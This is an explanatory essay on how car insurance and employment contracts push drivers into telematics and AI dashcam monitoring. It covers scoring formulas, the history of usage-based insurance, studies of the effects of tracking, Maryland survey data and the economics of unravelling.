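# How insurance and employment contracts can make AI monitoring of people compulsory

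## How monitoring gets into a contract

Car insurers, employers and large corporate customers use software to track how people behave, and they usually introduce it by contract. A driver lets a phone app record her braking in return for a cheaper policy. A haulage firm puts cameras in its cabs because its insurer asks for them, and its drivers accept the cameras because the firm makes that a condition of the job. In most places no statute requires this monitoring, but a person who needs the insurance or the job may have no practical way to refuse it.

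AI monitoring is the use of software to collect and score data on a person's behaviour. It includes cameras that detect a phone in a driver's hand and driving scores calculated with a fairly simple statistical formula. Car insurers have run such schemes since the late 1990s, so the basic ideas are easiest to learn from their schemes.

### Two drivers who look alike on paper

A premium is the price of insurance cover for a set period. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover an applicant, and on what terms. To price the people it accepts, an insurer sorts them into risk classes, which are groups that share traits linked to past claims. Progressive, one of the largest US car insurers, listed the traditional traits in a 1999 press release on The Auto Channel, *Progressive Testing New Product in Texas*, as the car's age, maker and value, and the driver's age, sex, marital status,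 home address and driving record. *Watch Where You're Going* (Heller and DeLong, 2021), a paper for the Consumer Federation of America, adds credit scores, occupation and education.

Suppose Ana and Ben are both 35, live on the same street, own the same model of car and have never made a claim. They belong to the same risk class. But Ana drives 4,000 miles a year, all by day, while Ben drives 15,000, often late at night, and reads messages at the wheel. Suppose Ana's claims will average $500 a year and Ben's $1,100. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $800, plus an amount to cover its own costs.

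At that price, full cover is a poor deal for Ana and a bargain for Ben, so Ana may cut back to the legal minimum while Ben buys all the cover he can get. Economists call this adverse selection, where higher-risk people tend to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from others. If enough people like Ana cut back, the average cost of covering those who remain rises towards $1,100, and the insurer has to raise the price.

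Moral hazard, a separate problem, is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Ben has less reason to put the phone away when the insurer pays for the dents.

A recording device in each car would help with both problems, since the insurer could charge Ana less and Ben would have a reason to change his habits. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, found signs of both effects at a major US insurer, where safer drivers chose monitoring and drove even more safely while monitored. In a 2015 study, the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, traced the idea of monitoring drivers to a 1929 paper by the actuary Paul Dorweiler, who named speed, mileage, driver habits and time of use as causes of accidents and regretted that no device existed to record them.

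### From sensor to consequence

Telematics means devices, apps and built-in car systems that record how someone drives and send the data to another party. Usage-based insurance is insurance whose price depends on this data.

This kind of monitoring has four steps. Sensors or a camera collect raw data, software picks out events such as a hard brake or a glance at a phone, a formula turns the events into a score, and somebody attaches a consequence to the score. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) covered 18 insurers, 16 of which ran telematics programmes. Together they listed more than forty items of data, including location, trip route, cornering, seat belt use, screen activation and when a customer unplugs the device. All 16 described their processes as fully automated.

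Many of the mistakes occur in event detection. Carscoops' *Your Insurer's App May Soon Judge Your Driving From Your Phone* (2026) points out that a phone in a moving car may belong to a passenger, and that an unlocked screen around the time of a crash does not prove that anyone was texting. Most of the Maryland insurers let customers flag a wrongly recorded trip, but often only within a few days.

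Insurers generally keep their scoring formulas secret. The car maker Tesla publishes the one behind Tesla's *Safety Score*, which makes it a useful specimen. It predicts the number of collisions per million miles that a person drives manually. With the constants rounded, it reads:

Predicted collisions = 0.328 × 1.259^B × 1.008^T × 1.002^F × 1.181^D × 1.030^N × 1.040^S × 1.011^U

Here B is hard braking, T is aggressive turning, F is following too closely, D is forced disengagement of the car's driver-assistance software, N is late-night driving, S is speeding and U is driving unbuckled. The score is 118.83 minus 57.44 times the prediction. A driver with zeros throughout gets 100. One unit of hard braking raises predicted collisions by about 26% and lowers the score to about 95. Ten units of late-night driving, with every other factor at zero, lower it to about 93. Heller and DeLong worry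 about that case because the score would penalize a careful night-shift worker for her working hours.

When an employer scores its drivers, it can control both the measurement and what follows from it. Motive, which sells AI dashcams to trucking fleets, explains in *Safety Score* that it counts unsafe events per 1,000 miles over the latest four weeks and deducts points from 100, down to a floor of 50. When the camera faces both the road and the driver, the default weights give phone use 10 of the 50 points at stake, tailgating 9 and stop sign violations 7. Phone use, distraction and seat belts together make up 21 of the 50, and the default for road-facing cameras leaves out all three. Fleet managers can change the weights. They can also make detection less sensitive, which raises scores without any change in the driving. Each company decides what score earns a driver the full bonus.

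### A short history of usage-based insurance

Progressive began selling a product called Autograph to Houston drivers in August 1998 and extended it across Texas a year later. A device in each car used a cellular link to report when, where and how much the car travelled. Progressive put the average saving in Houston at 25%, but it dropped the scheme because installing satellite positioning and cellular hardware one car at a time cost too much. Only hundreds of policyholders had joined, according to Insurance & Technology's *Risks of Being on Bleeding Edge*.

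The US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 removed much of the hardware cost of monitoring drivers. To control exhaust emissions, they required a diagnostic computer in every light vehicle from the 1996 model year, and insurers could plug a cheap recorder into the standard socket for reading it. In August 2004, Progressive's next pilot offered 5,000 Minnesota drivers a logger that they plugged in themselves (F&I and Showroom, *Usage-based Auto Insurance Tested in Progressive's Pilot Program*, 2004). By 2009 the company was selling a version called MyRate in Texas. Customers got up to 10% off for joining. At renewal they could save 25% or more, or pay up to 9% extra, and every policy period included a $30 technology charge (Insurance Journal, 2009).

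Progressive's later programme, Snapshot, initially only lowered prices. In March 2015 the company disclosed that a new version would raise rates for a small number of drivers. Carrier Management (2015) reported this as a first, although MyRate had included a surcharge six years earlier. Progressive's chief executive had earlier lamented that some customers were reluctant to sign up.

Phones then took over much of the plug-in device's work. They cost the insurer nothing to install, and they can detect handheld calls and screen taps. In September 2026 the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions and the telematics firm IMS announced a scoring system that needs no separate tracking app, because it runs inside the app an insurer already offers for policy documents. The phone calculates the score, and the insurer receives the result instead of the raw driving data. Drivers have to agree to take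 part. LexisNexis says the method could cut the running cost of a usage-based programme by 50 to 80%, but neither company has named an insurer that will use it.

Insurers also got driving data that came from car makers, often without drivers' consent. Attorneys general from 36 US states alleged that General Motors enrolled millions of people in its Smart Driver feature between 2016 and 2024 and sold their driving data to brokers, who sold it on to insurers. GM agreed in October 2026 to pay $220 million to settle the case (Smalley 2026, *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*). Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million. A separate order from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, bars GM from passing such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get customers'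 express consent before it collects or shares data from their cars, with some exceptions.

Trucking companies began monitoring drivers through video. In May 2015 Swift Transportation, one of the largest US freight carriers, began fitting cameras that faced the driver as well as the road. Fortune (2015) linked the move to the cost of crashes, since settlements routinely exceeded the $750,000 of insurance that federal rules required. Software soon replaced some of the human review of footage. FleetOwner's *Samsara delves into AI fleet safety, upgrades camera features* (2018) describes cameras that recognise distraction and tailgating and automatically alert the fleet manager.

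Still only a minority of private motorists choose monitoring. In Maryland, 9.49% of the surveyed insurers' policies were in a telematics programme in 2021 and 13.23% in 2023.

### Four forms of monitoring term

A contract can attach monitoring to four things, each putting more pressure on the person than the last. The sample clauses below are invented.

The mildest way to put monitoring into a contract is to offer a discount for it. A hypothetical clause might read, "We will cut your renewal premium by up to 20% if you keep our driving app switched on for six months." A person who declines pays the ordinary price. Some discounts depend on safe driving, while others require only participation. Allstate, for instance, took 3% off for joining its programme, however the customer drove. Heller and DeLong object to participation discounts and argue that savings should come only from measured safety.

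The next kind of clause charges people more for refusing to be monitored. An invented example is "We will add 25% to the premium of any policyholder who declines the driving app." This can produce the same prices as a discount for accepting. If the standard price is $1,000 and tracked drivers get 20% off, they pay $800 and everyone else pays $1,000. If the standard price is $800 and refusers pay 25% more, both groups pay the same as before. The change in the untracked price over the years matters more than the wording, because an insurer that lets that price drift upwards turns a discount into a surcharge without changing the clause. Progressive's 2015 change raised the price for bad driving under observation, not for refusing to be observed. *Black box car insurance rules*, from the British insurer Marshmallow, describes something closer to a charge for refusal, since a customer whose device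 stops reporting may face a higher premium.

An underwriting condition makes monitoring a requirement for getting a policy, so customers cannot pay more to avoid it. Such a clause might read, "We will sell this policy only to drivers who fit our tracking device within 14 days." British "black box" policies, which insurers often aim at young drivers, work this way. Tesco Bank (2018) made the box a condition of purchase, and RAC (2020) told customers that it would cancel the policy if they failed to fit the box within 14 days or ever removed it. Insurers can also make cover depend on the driving score. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about financial firms in Britain, says in *Telematics (black box) vehicle insurance* that it will usually accept a cancellation for low scores if the policy terms allow it, the data look sound and the customer had a reasonable chance to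 improve.

In commercial insurance, the condition falls on the company that owns the vehicles. Some insurers require cameras or other telematics before they will cover a fleet, according to the broker Gallagher's *Can Cameras in Construction Fleets Lower Your Insurance Premiums*. An American Transportation Research Institute survey found that 35% of insurers required road-facing cameras and none required driver-facing ones, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *How Driver-Facing Cameras Can Help or Hinder Legal Cases and Insurance Claims*.

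The harshest form of monitoring requirement is a condition for paying a claim. An invented example is "We will pay for damage to your car only if the device was recording when the damage occurred." An applicant who dislikes an underwriting condition can look for another insurer before buying, but a driver who fails to meet a claim condition finds out after the crash, when no other insurer will cover the loss.

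A real clause of this type appears in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5579129*, a 2025 decision about a customer called Miss G. She had accepted that if her device was not fitted, working and charged, her cover would shrink to the legal minimum. The ombudsman called this a common requirement in telematics policies. Miss G complained about the cancellation of her policy, not about an unpaid claim. The broker had ended the policy after the device stopped transmitting and she did not call back to confirm that a reset had worked. She said new cover cost her £1,000 more. The ombudsman found that the broker had missed chances to warn her but did not uphold the complaint, leaving her with the £200 the broker had already offered.

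Employers use terms much like those of insurers. A safety bonus that depends on a dashcam score works like an insurance discount, and a job offer that depends on accepting the camera works like an underwriting condition.

### Who writes the rule

Legal mandates and contract terms differ in who writes them, who enforces them and what happens to people who refuse. Legislators or public agencies write a mandate, officials and courts enforce it, and a person who refuses risks a fine or the loss of a licence. In Britain, for example, licensing authorities decide whether taxi drivers must have cameras, as Acorn Insurance's *CCTV and Dashcam Rules for UK Taxi Drivers* (2025) explains, and no insurer can waive the rule. With a black box policy, the insurer writes the term and enforces it by raising the price, cancelling the policy or withholding payment. Courts or an ombudsman get involved only if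 the customer complains. A customer who refuses loses money or the contract, but another company may offer better terms.

The law often requires people to enter the contract. Every US state except New Hampshire, for example, requires drivers to buy car insurance, and insurers then write the terms. Legislators can also limit those terms. Miss G's insurer could not reduce her cover below the legal minimum, and Maryland forbids insurers, with a few exceptions, to make tracking an underwriting condition for private cars. Elsewhere, such a condition is in effect compulsory if a person cannot find an affordable offer without it.

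Monitoring people is also different from monitoring AI systems, where someone tests or logs the software's behaviour. Tesla's score shows how easily the two can be confused. Tesla gives a score of 100 to every mile that its self-driving software drives under a driver's supervision, and it combines those miles with the manual ones in a second score. A person who scores 80 at the wheel and lets the software drive half the miles therefore gets a combined score of 90, which doesn't measure how well the software drove.

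Insurers' oversight of their own scoring software is also uneven. The Maryland regulator asked the 16 insurers whether they had a written governance programme for the algorithms or AI in their telematics. Nine said yes, two were preparing one, and three had none, although one of those three said it used no AI.

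## What tracking drivers achieves for insurers and for drivers

Tracking can lower an insurer's claims in two ways. People may drive more carefully because a device is recording them, or the insurer may use the recordings to identify customers who were already careful. Tracked drivers will have fewer claims in either case, but only the first effect prevents crashes. The second mostly moves money between drivers, so the case for requiring tracking depends on the size of each effect.

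### The same drivers with and without the device

Jin and Vasserman measured both effects using one US insurer's records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The insurer offered tracking to new customers just before they saw their prices. Those who accepted plugged a small device into the car and drove with it for 100 to 150 days of their first six-month policy. They knew that the insurer penalised high mileage, night driving, speeding and harsh braking, but not how it used these to set a price. The device could beep when it recorded bad driving. Drivers who joined got an average of 4.6% off their first premium, and the insurer then used their score to adjust the price at every later renewal.

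Tracking ended after the first policy period, so Jin and Vasserman could compare each driver's claims with and without it. They counted liability claims, which are claims for harm to other people, during the tracked half-year and again in the following year. To remove any trend that affected everyone, they subtracted the change in claims over the same periods among drivers who were never tracked. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. They also held constant the traits that the insurer used for pricing, such as age, car and driving record.

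Drivers made 0.009 fewer claims per half-year while tracked than afterwards, a difference of 23%. The device was in use for only 142 days of the half-year on average, and scaling the figure up to a fully tracked period gives 29.5%, the source of the 30% that people usually quote from the study. As a check, the same comparison was run between later periods, when nobody had a device, and it showed no difference between the groups.

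The 30% therefore measures how much claims rose once the device was gone. Jin and Vasserman looked for lasting improvements in drivers' habits and found none. If they are right, an insurer that tracks people for six months gets about six months of safer driving.

In the same study, tracked drivers made on average 0.014 fewer claims during the first half-year than untracked drivers with the same traits. Changed behaviour accounts for 0.009 of that difference, or 64%, and the rest comes from safer people choosing to be tracked. The scores also gave the insurer new information. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims in the next half-year, with no device in the car. Drivers in the best fifth of scores went on to make 60% fewer claims than people who had declined tracking, and those in the worst fifth made 40% more.

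Of the drivers who started tracking, 27% did not finish, and nearly all of them quit during a penalty-free period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. The study counted them as untracked. Crashes do not seem to have made them quit, since only 13 of more than 10,000 claims by tracked drivers fell within a week of the driver quitting.

These figures come from the 2021 version of the study, the latest one listed on IDEAS/RePEc's *Shoshana Vasserman*, an index of the economist's publications.

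### What makes people drive better

A tracked driver has money at stake, gets feedback and knows the insurer is watching. Jin and Vasserman say they cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of being observed. It matters for policy which of these changes driving, because an insurer has to collect data to reward good driving, whereas a phone or a car could warn the driver without sending data to anyone.

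Some evidence suggests that warnings work by themselves. Jin (2023) used sensor data to study drivers who hold their phones at the wheel. Holding a phone raised their accident risk, but they did not cut back when their insurance cover changed or when bad weather made it more dangerous. Neither result fits well with the theory of moral hazard, in which people weigh the cost of a crash and adjust. A single text message warning them about the risk reduced handheld phone use by 15%, and the reduction lasted. Jin concludes that many drivers aren't paying attention to the danger.

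Feedback does not reach all drivers equally, however. In *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?*, Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues (2025) studied customers of a company that sells a telematics policy and found that those who used the app more improved more. This is a correlation, and drivers who open the app often may already be trying to improve. The researchers warn that the analysis has to distinguish between groups of drivers with different abilities and allow for changes over time.

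People in the industry disagree about what makes tracking valuable. Carbone and Taub (2018), an industry researcher and an actuary, report that the best telematics programmes around the world gained more from lower claims costs, changed driving and the self-selection of good customers than from pricing. A research summary from Toronto Metropolitan University reports that adding tracking data to the traditional factors did not change the price much for most drivers. Yet many insurers use tracking mainly to set prices. In a Maryland Insurance Administration survey, 13 of the 16 insurers with telematics programmes assessed the data at renewal, and many of those then kept the driver's score fixed unless the driver asked to be tracked again. A fixed score sorts customers but gives them little reason to drive differently after the first few months.

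*The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification*, published in *Management Science*, describes a field experiment using data from an insurance company and its car rental partner. The paper reports that tracking affected driving even after the tracking ended, but in different directions for different people. Some had formed better habits. For others, the outside incentive seems to have displaced their own reasons for taking care. An average close to zero, like the one Jin and Vasserman found, could hide these opposite effects.

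### Who gets the savings

To value the programme, Jin and Vasserman modelled how customers choose between insurers, levels of cover and tracking. They fitted the model to 283,000 drivers in three neighbouring Midwestern states and simulated the same market without tracking. With tracking, drivers were better off by an average of $11.6 a year, the insurer's profit was $7.9 per driver higher, a rise of 23.6%, and rival insurers lost $6.2 per driver. The net gain was $13.3 per driver per year, or 1.7% of the premium, after the insurer's cost of about $35 for each person it tracks.

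These averages are so small partly because they include the great majority of drivers, whom nobody tracked. Without the change in driving, the model's total falls to $4.8, so better driving accounts for 64% of the gain. That happens to match its share of the difference in claims. Sorting drivers more accurately added little. It could have helped by letting safe drivers buy more cover, but the amount of cover people bought rose by only 0.28%.

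The insurer does not have to pass on all the savings that tracking reveals. Ana, from the earlier example, costs $500 a year to insure but looks like an $800 risk. Once her insurer has tracked her, it knows her true cost, while its rivals still expect her to cost $800, so it can keep her by charging slightly less than they do. In the real programme, drivers who completed tracking made 22% fewer claims over the next half-year than people who had declined, and their average renewal discount was 7%. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the ordinary price already reflected some of the difference in claims and a premium covers more than claims.

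Jin and Vasserman also simulated a market where the insurer sets whatever tracking prices earn it the most, and another where it has to share its tracking data with competitors.

| | Prices as observed | Most profitable prices | Forced data sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all drivers tracked | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Insurer's yearly profit per driver | $46.5 | $61.2 | $49.3 |
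| Yearly gain to the average driver, compared with observed prices | – | $4.7 | $2.2 |

With the most profitable prices, the insurer pays people generously to join and keeps more of the savings later. It raises the price for those who decline by only 2.7%, because they could move to a rival. If insurers must share the data, rivals can poach the safe drivers, so the insurer has less reason to recruit drivers into monitoring. The paper uses this to argue against forced sharing and suggests giving insurers exclusive use of the data for a limited time, as with a patent. But drivers still do better under forced sharing than they did at the prices the insurer actually charged, so the argument holds only if insurers would otherwise move to the generous discounts in the middle column.

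The main estimate also depends on the price for untracked drivers staying the same. It did at this insurer, partly because some state regulators dislike price increases of any kind. If that price rose, drivers who declined tracking would pay for some of the $11.6.

### From volunteers to everyone

Some writers want far more drivers to be tracked. A 2023 article in the Journal of Legal Analysis, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Researcher from University of Chicago Provides Details of New Studies and Findings*, criticises US states that restrict the technology. It weighs the privacy reasons for the restrictions against the lives lost because of them, and concludes that the benefits of tracking "dramatically outweigh" its drawbacks. The number of lives lost depends on how drivers who have not volunteered would respond to tracking, which the study of 2012 to 2016 cannot show.

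The 30% figure from Jin and Vasserman describes people who chose tracking and finished it, usually 10 to 20% of those eligible. They expect a smaller effect across the whole population, because drivers who declined may be less able to change how they drive. The reward was also unusual, in that drivers were building a reputation during a short trial that would affect their prices for years. A scheme that paid directly for each careful month might have a larger or smaller effect. For these reasons, Jin and Vasserman kept their simulations close to the existing programme and did not extend them to a market where most people are tracked.

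If 15% of drivers volunteer for tracking and cut their claims by 30%, total claims fall by 4.5%, assuming all drivers start with the same number of claims. If the law then compels the other 85% to join and they respond just as strongly, the total reduction is 30%. If they cut their claims by only 10%, the total reduction is 13%, and a government that had applied the volunteers' figure to everyone would have promised more than twice the reduction it got.

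Drivers who refuse tracking would also lose something by accepting it. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would need to expect a gain of $93 before accepting, because of the loss of privacy, the extra effort at the wheel and the hassle of deciding. The average driver's liability claims come to $164 per half-year, so a 30% reduction would save about $49. Even if every kind of claim fell by 30%, the saving would be about $97. That is only about $4 more than the $93, which is not enough to cover the $35 cost of the device and its administration.

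This is a rough calculation, and it can be challenged from the other side. It leaves out serious injuries that cost more than the policy pays. Some of the $93 may also reflect misunderstanding of how tracking works. According to the paper, a mandate would eliminate that part, but its size could not be determined.

Wider tracking might also make the roads safer for everyone, including people without a device. Daniel Vignon, a transport economist at New York University, hopes to find out in future research what percentage of drivers would need monitoring to make the whole system safer, according to Futurum Careers' *Driving road safety forward through connected insurance*.

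### What happened to prices in Maryland

In December 2024, the Maryland Insurance Administration surveyed insurers that together held 80.9% of the state's private car market. In 2023, 303,845 policies (13.23%) were in a telematics programme. The regulator asked what had happened to enrolled customers' bills when they renewed.

| Effect of the tracking score at renewal, 2023 | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
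| Lower | 82,170 | 31.16% |
| Higher | 62,233 | 23.6% |
| No change | 119,300 | 45.24% |

These shares are out of 263,703 policies, because the regulator left out programmes that never change the price at renewal. The "no change" group is too large, since some customers who joined in 2023 did not come up for renewal until 2024. The table gives the direction of the tracking adjustment, but not its size or the change in the final bill. If an insurer raised a customer's tracking factor while her premium fell for some other reason, the survey would count that as an increase.

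The Maryland Insurance Administration concluded that enrolling gave a policyholder only about a 31% chance of a lower premium. That is too pessimistic, because many of the unchanged policies had not yet come up for renewal. Of the premiums that changed, 57% fell and 43% rose. But the survey omits customers who cancelled or left the programme during the year. Many of the dropouts in Jin and Vasserman's study left after seeing what discount to expect. If Maryland drivers behaved the same way, the survey left out many people who were heading for an increase.

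The insurer in the earlier study rarely charged tracked drivers more, but in Maryland there were about three price increases for every four reductions. Programmes can differ, but a customer who signs up today could end up paying more.

Many of the Maryland insurers keep the data for 5 to 25 years, long after the trial ends, and a few keep it indefinitely unless a law sets a limit. The insurers use it to design future cover and to support proposals for new rates. Eleven of the 16 have an outside company collect the data, though many say that this company deletes its copy after passing it on.

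Some drivers are tracked without having consented themselves. All 16 insurers ask the policyholder for consent, and most also ask each driver. But when the programme uses a device fitted to the car, some insurers ask only the policyholder, and the device records anyone who drives. Some also let an adult consent on behalf of a minor. If one person in a household declines, most insurers give that person a neutral score and average it with the others.

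### How well a score fits one driver

Tracking data predict claims across large groups. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023), by statisticians at the University of Toronto, links large changes in speed, higher top speeds, night driving and harsh braking to more claims. It also shows that expected claims rise more slowly than distance. Ben drives almost four times as far as Ana, but that alone would not give him four times as many claims. An insurer that charged strictly by the mile would tend to overcharge people like him for their mileage, even if their texting justified a higher price.

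*A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) notes that one established way of analysing driving signals works well for detecting aggressive driving but less well for drowsy or inattentive driving. A tired driver can hold a steady speed and brake gently until the crash. The paper also notes that most telematics scores predict how often a driver will claim, not how much the claims will cost.

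Even a good model leaves a lot of uncertainty about an individual driver. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) applies a pricing model to artificial data on 98,058 policyholders, built to resemble a real Canadian programme. One simulated driver travels mostly in the evening rush hour and has at least one episode of extreme acceleration and braking. The model predicts a claim frequency of 22% for this driver, which would set the price, but the upper bound at 80% confidence is 39%.

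The paper also calculates that the driver could lower the prediction to 7%, with an upper bound of 18%, by moving to the morning rush hour and avoiding all extreme acceleration and braking. Drivers can learn to brake earlier, but someone who works fixed shifts can't easily change when she commutes, so a price that depends on the time of day penalises her timetable as well as her driving. Heller and DeLong made the same objection to how Tesla's score treats night driving. Night drivers do make more claims on average, but that average includes people coming home from bars as well as nurses coming home from work.

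Tracking may also distort the behaviour it is meant to measure. Suppose that in an ordinary week Ana brakes hard twice and Ben ten times. With a tracking device in the car, Ana still brakes hard twice, but Ben cuts down to three. Their scores are now nearly the same, so the insurer gives Ben a discount that his normal driving does not justify. An insurer could correct for this if everybody improved by the same proportion. However, *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* found that the size of the improvement depended on how people normally drove, which is what the insurer is trying to find out. Ignoring that link could more than double the share of drivers put in the wrong risk class, and tracking then did worse than the traditional method based on customer profiles.

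This result casts some doubt on Jin and Vasserman's model, which assumes that tracking improves everyone's driving equally. They had some evidence for this, because they found no systematic differences in improvement between groups of customers. But they could compare customers only by traits the insurer had on file, and the field experiment concerns differences that those records do not show. Their scores still predicted claims after the device was removed, so the distortion did not make tracking useless at that insurer, though it may have made the scores less accurate than they appeared.

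Bias also comes from differences in who agrees to be tracked. Jin and Vasserman estimate that older and more educated customers mind tracking less, as do people with newer cars and cleaner records. Discounts for being tracked will therefore tend to go to people whom insurers already treat well, even if the score is fair to everyone who has one.

### When tracking is accurate enough to spread

The possibility of a wrong score may explain why so few people accept tracking. LMU's *New Publication in the Journal of Risk and Insurance* (2023) summarises a theoretical model of this problem by Julia Holzapfel, Richard Peter and Andreas Richter. The model starts from the usual remedy for moral hazard, in which an insurer that cannot see how a customer drives makes her pay part of any loss. This gives her a reason to be careful, but less protection than she would like.

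Tracking is another way to encourage care. The insurer can reward good driving with a discount, so it can cover more of the customer's losses. But the tracker makes mistakes. A careful driver may get a bad score and lose the discount, a risk she did not face under the ordinary policy. If mistakes are common enough, this risk outweighs the benefit of the extra cover and she prefers the ordinary policy. Holzapfel, Peter and Richter show that tracking is therefore not used until it reaches a certain level of accuracy.

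A simplified example with invented numbers shows why accuracy matters so much. Suppose that driving carefully for a year costs someone the equivalent of $60 in time and effort. The tracker labels a driver correctly with probability p, whether she is careful or careless. A careful driver gets the discount with probability p and a careless one gets it by mistake with probability 1 − p, so taking care raises her chances by 2p − 1. The discount D makes care worthwhile only if

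(2p − 1) × D ≥ $60

If a tracker is right 95% of the time, a $67 discount is enough to make careful driving worthwhile, and a careful driver misses out on it one time in twenty. If the tracker is right only 60% of the time, the discount has to be $300, and a careful driver misses out two times in five. The less accurate the tracker, the larger the discount has to be and the more chance determines who gets it.

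Peter thinks real customers reason in roughly this way. Snee, writing for the University of Iowa's business school, reports Peter's view that people cannot work out how the scoring algorithm operates and fear it will label them bad drivers. Some of the fear is reasonable, because a sensor that records a sudden swerve does not detect whether the driver was avoiding a crash. One German insurer dropped a trial of usage-based policies because its staff could not keep up with calls from customers explaining why a particular incident should not count against them. When Snee wrote, 25 years after such schemes first appeared, about 5% of cars worldwide were in them.

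Jin and Vasserman estimate that the accuracy of the score has little effect on how many customers accept tracking, because customers are only moderately averse to risk. Customers' dislike of being tracked, which is equivalent to $93, matters much more, as does their reluctance to switch insurers. Carbone and Taub cite a survey by the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, which found that customers were also put off because usage-based insurance has no single stable price.

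These accounts lead to different predictions. If people hold back because they fear a wrong score, better sensors and clearer formulas should get them to enroll without any pressure. If they dislike being watched even when the score is accurate, insurers will have to pay them more to accept it or charge them more for refusing. The $93 cannot show which account is right, because it includes all the reluctance that remains after the model accounts for prices and risk, whether from distrust of the algorithm or concern for privacy.

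## Unravelling: how voluntary disclosure can become universal

The $93 estimate does not account for how drivers who accept tracking can raise the price for those who refuse it. An insurer bases its ordinary premium on the average claims of the customers who pay it, so the premium rises when careful drivers move to a tracked policy. The higher price may persuade the next most careful driver to accept tracking, which raises the average again. Economists call this process unravelling. If nothing interrupts it, everyone ends up either tracked or paying the price of the worst driver in the group, even though no law or contract requires tracking.

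### The crate of oranges

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the argument independently in 1981, in papers about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011), a US law review article, retells it with a crate that holds up to 100 oranges. The buyer cannot open the crate before it ships, because the fruit would rot. A seller with 100 oranges announces the number, since the buyer would otherwise assume he had fewer and offer less. If a seller with 99 keeps quiet, the buyer lumps him in with everyone who has 98 or fewer, so he announces his number too. The same reasoning applies to each seller in turn, down to the one with a single orange.

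No rule obliges any of these sellers to speak, but the result depends on several conditions:

- The seller knows how many oranges he has, and the buyer knows that he knows.
- The buyer can check the number later, and a seller who lied pays a heavy penalty.
- Announcing the number costs the seller nothing.
- Every buyer prefers more oranges to fewer.
- The buyer works out what silence implies and offers less to a silent seller.

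In car insurance, the driver is in the position of the seller and the insurer in that of the buyer. Before telematics, a careful driver could only say that she was careful, and a careless driver could say the same. A tracking device lets the insurer check. Peppet therefore argued that unravelling had become a practical problem, though privacy scholars had treated it mostly as a theoretical curiosity.

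### Five drivers and one price

Suppose five drivers look identical to their insurer, but their expected claims are $400, $600, $800, $1,000 and $1,200 a year. A tracked driver pays a premium equal to her own expected claims, and an untracked driver pays the average for all untracked drivers. For simplicity, the insurer has no other costs, tracking does not change how anyone drives, and the drivers decide one at a time whether to be tracked, starting with the safest.

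| Drivers still untracked (by expected claims) | Untracked price | What the safest of them saves by accepting tracking |
|---|---|---|
| All five | $800 | $400 |
| $600, $800, $1,000, $1,200 | $900 | $300 |
| $800, $1,000, $1,200 | $1,000 | $200 |
| $1,000, $1,200 | $1,100 | $100 |
| $1,200 | $1,200 | $0 |

If nobody minds being tracked, drivers keep accepting the device until only the last one in the table is left. He can refuse it, but the insurer then knows exactly what he costs and charges him $1,200.

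Now suppose each driver would pay up to $250 to avoid tracking. The $400 driver accepts tracking because she saves $400. The untracked price rises to $900, so the $600 driver can save $300 and also accepts. The $800 driver would save only $200, so she refuses and the process stops. Two drivers are tracked, and the other three each pay $1,000 instead of $800, although their own behavior hasn't changed.

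The $600 driver is also worse off. Her new premium plus the $250 comes to $850, and she used to pay $800. She accepts tracking only because refusing would now cost her $900. Only the $400 driver gains, by $150. The five premiums still add up to $4,000, so the drivers as a group have put up with $500 worth of unwanted monitoring and saved nothing on premiums.

That result changes if tracking makes people drive better. Suppose it cuts everyone's claims by 30%, the figure for Jin and Vasserman's volunteers, and the insurer passes on the whole saving. All five drivers then accept tracking. Even the riskiest does, because an $840 premium plus $250 worth of dislike for the device comes to $1,090, which is less than the $1,200 premium without it. In total, claims fall by $1,200 and the drivers' dislike of the device comes to $1,250, so the group roughly breaks even. Compared with no tracking at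 all, the two safest drivers gain and the other three lose. The group could gain overall if the total also counted injury costs above what the policy pays.

### Silence as a bad sign

Privacy law mostly tries to give people control over their own information. Peppet objects that control does not help much against unravelling, because if a person can release her data, others can pressure her to release it. A refusal then becomes information too. Peppet cites a company that was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León. One of its executives expected everyone to join eventually, since "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you" than taking part.

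Peppet concedes the harm is hard to define. A critic could reply that a bad driver has no right to hide his record and let careful drivers pay for him, and that prices are more efficient when they match each person's risk. Peppet answers with the story of a student who learned that another woman was telling every interviewer she did not plan to have children in the next five years. The other candidates felt they had to say something similar, because employers might take their silence to mean that they did plan to have children.

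The critic's reply also fits the five drivers badly. The $800 driver refuses tracking because she dislikes it, so she pays $1,000 a year, $200 more than she costs the insurer. The extra money subsidises the $1,200 driver, who also pays $1,000.

Peppet also looked for markets where disclosure had not become universal. One study found that, before the law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressing consistently printed them and makers of fattier dressings did not. Shoppers could not tell whether an unlabelled dressing was moderately or extremely fatty. In another study, of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that made admission test scores optional, the best scorers disclosed them, but African-American and female applicants were more likely to withhold reasonable scores. The researchers suggested that these applicants resisted using the test because they shared a belief that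 it was unfair.

Peppet did not expect such limits to protect insurance customers. Unlike shoppers, insurers employ people to work out what it implies when someone withholds information, and Peppet thought social norms rarely protect information that is worth money.

### Why most drivers are still untracked

When Peppet wrote, Progressive's MyRate had about ten thousand customers. By 2017, insurers with more than 60% of the US car insurance market offered tracking, according to Jin and Vasserman. Yet only about 13% of the surveyed policies in Maryland were in a telematics programme in 2023. Unravelling has therefore been much slower than the simple argument predicts, and several features of the market help explain why.

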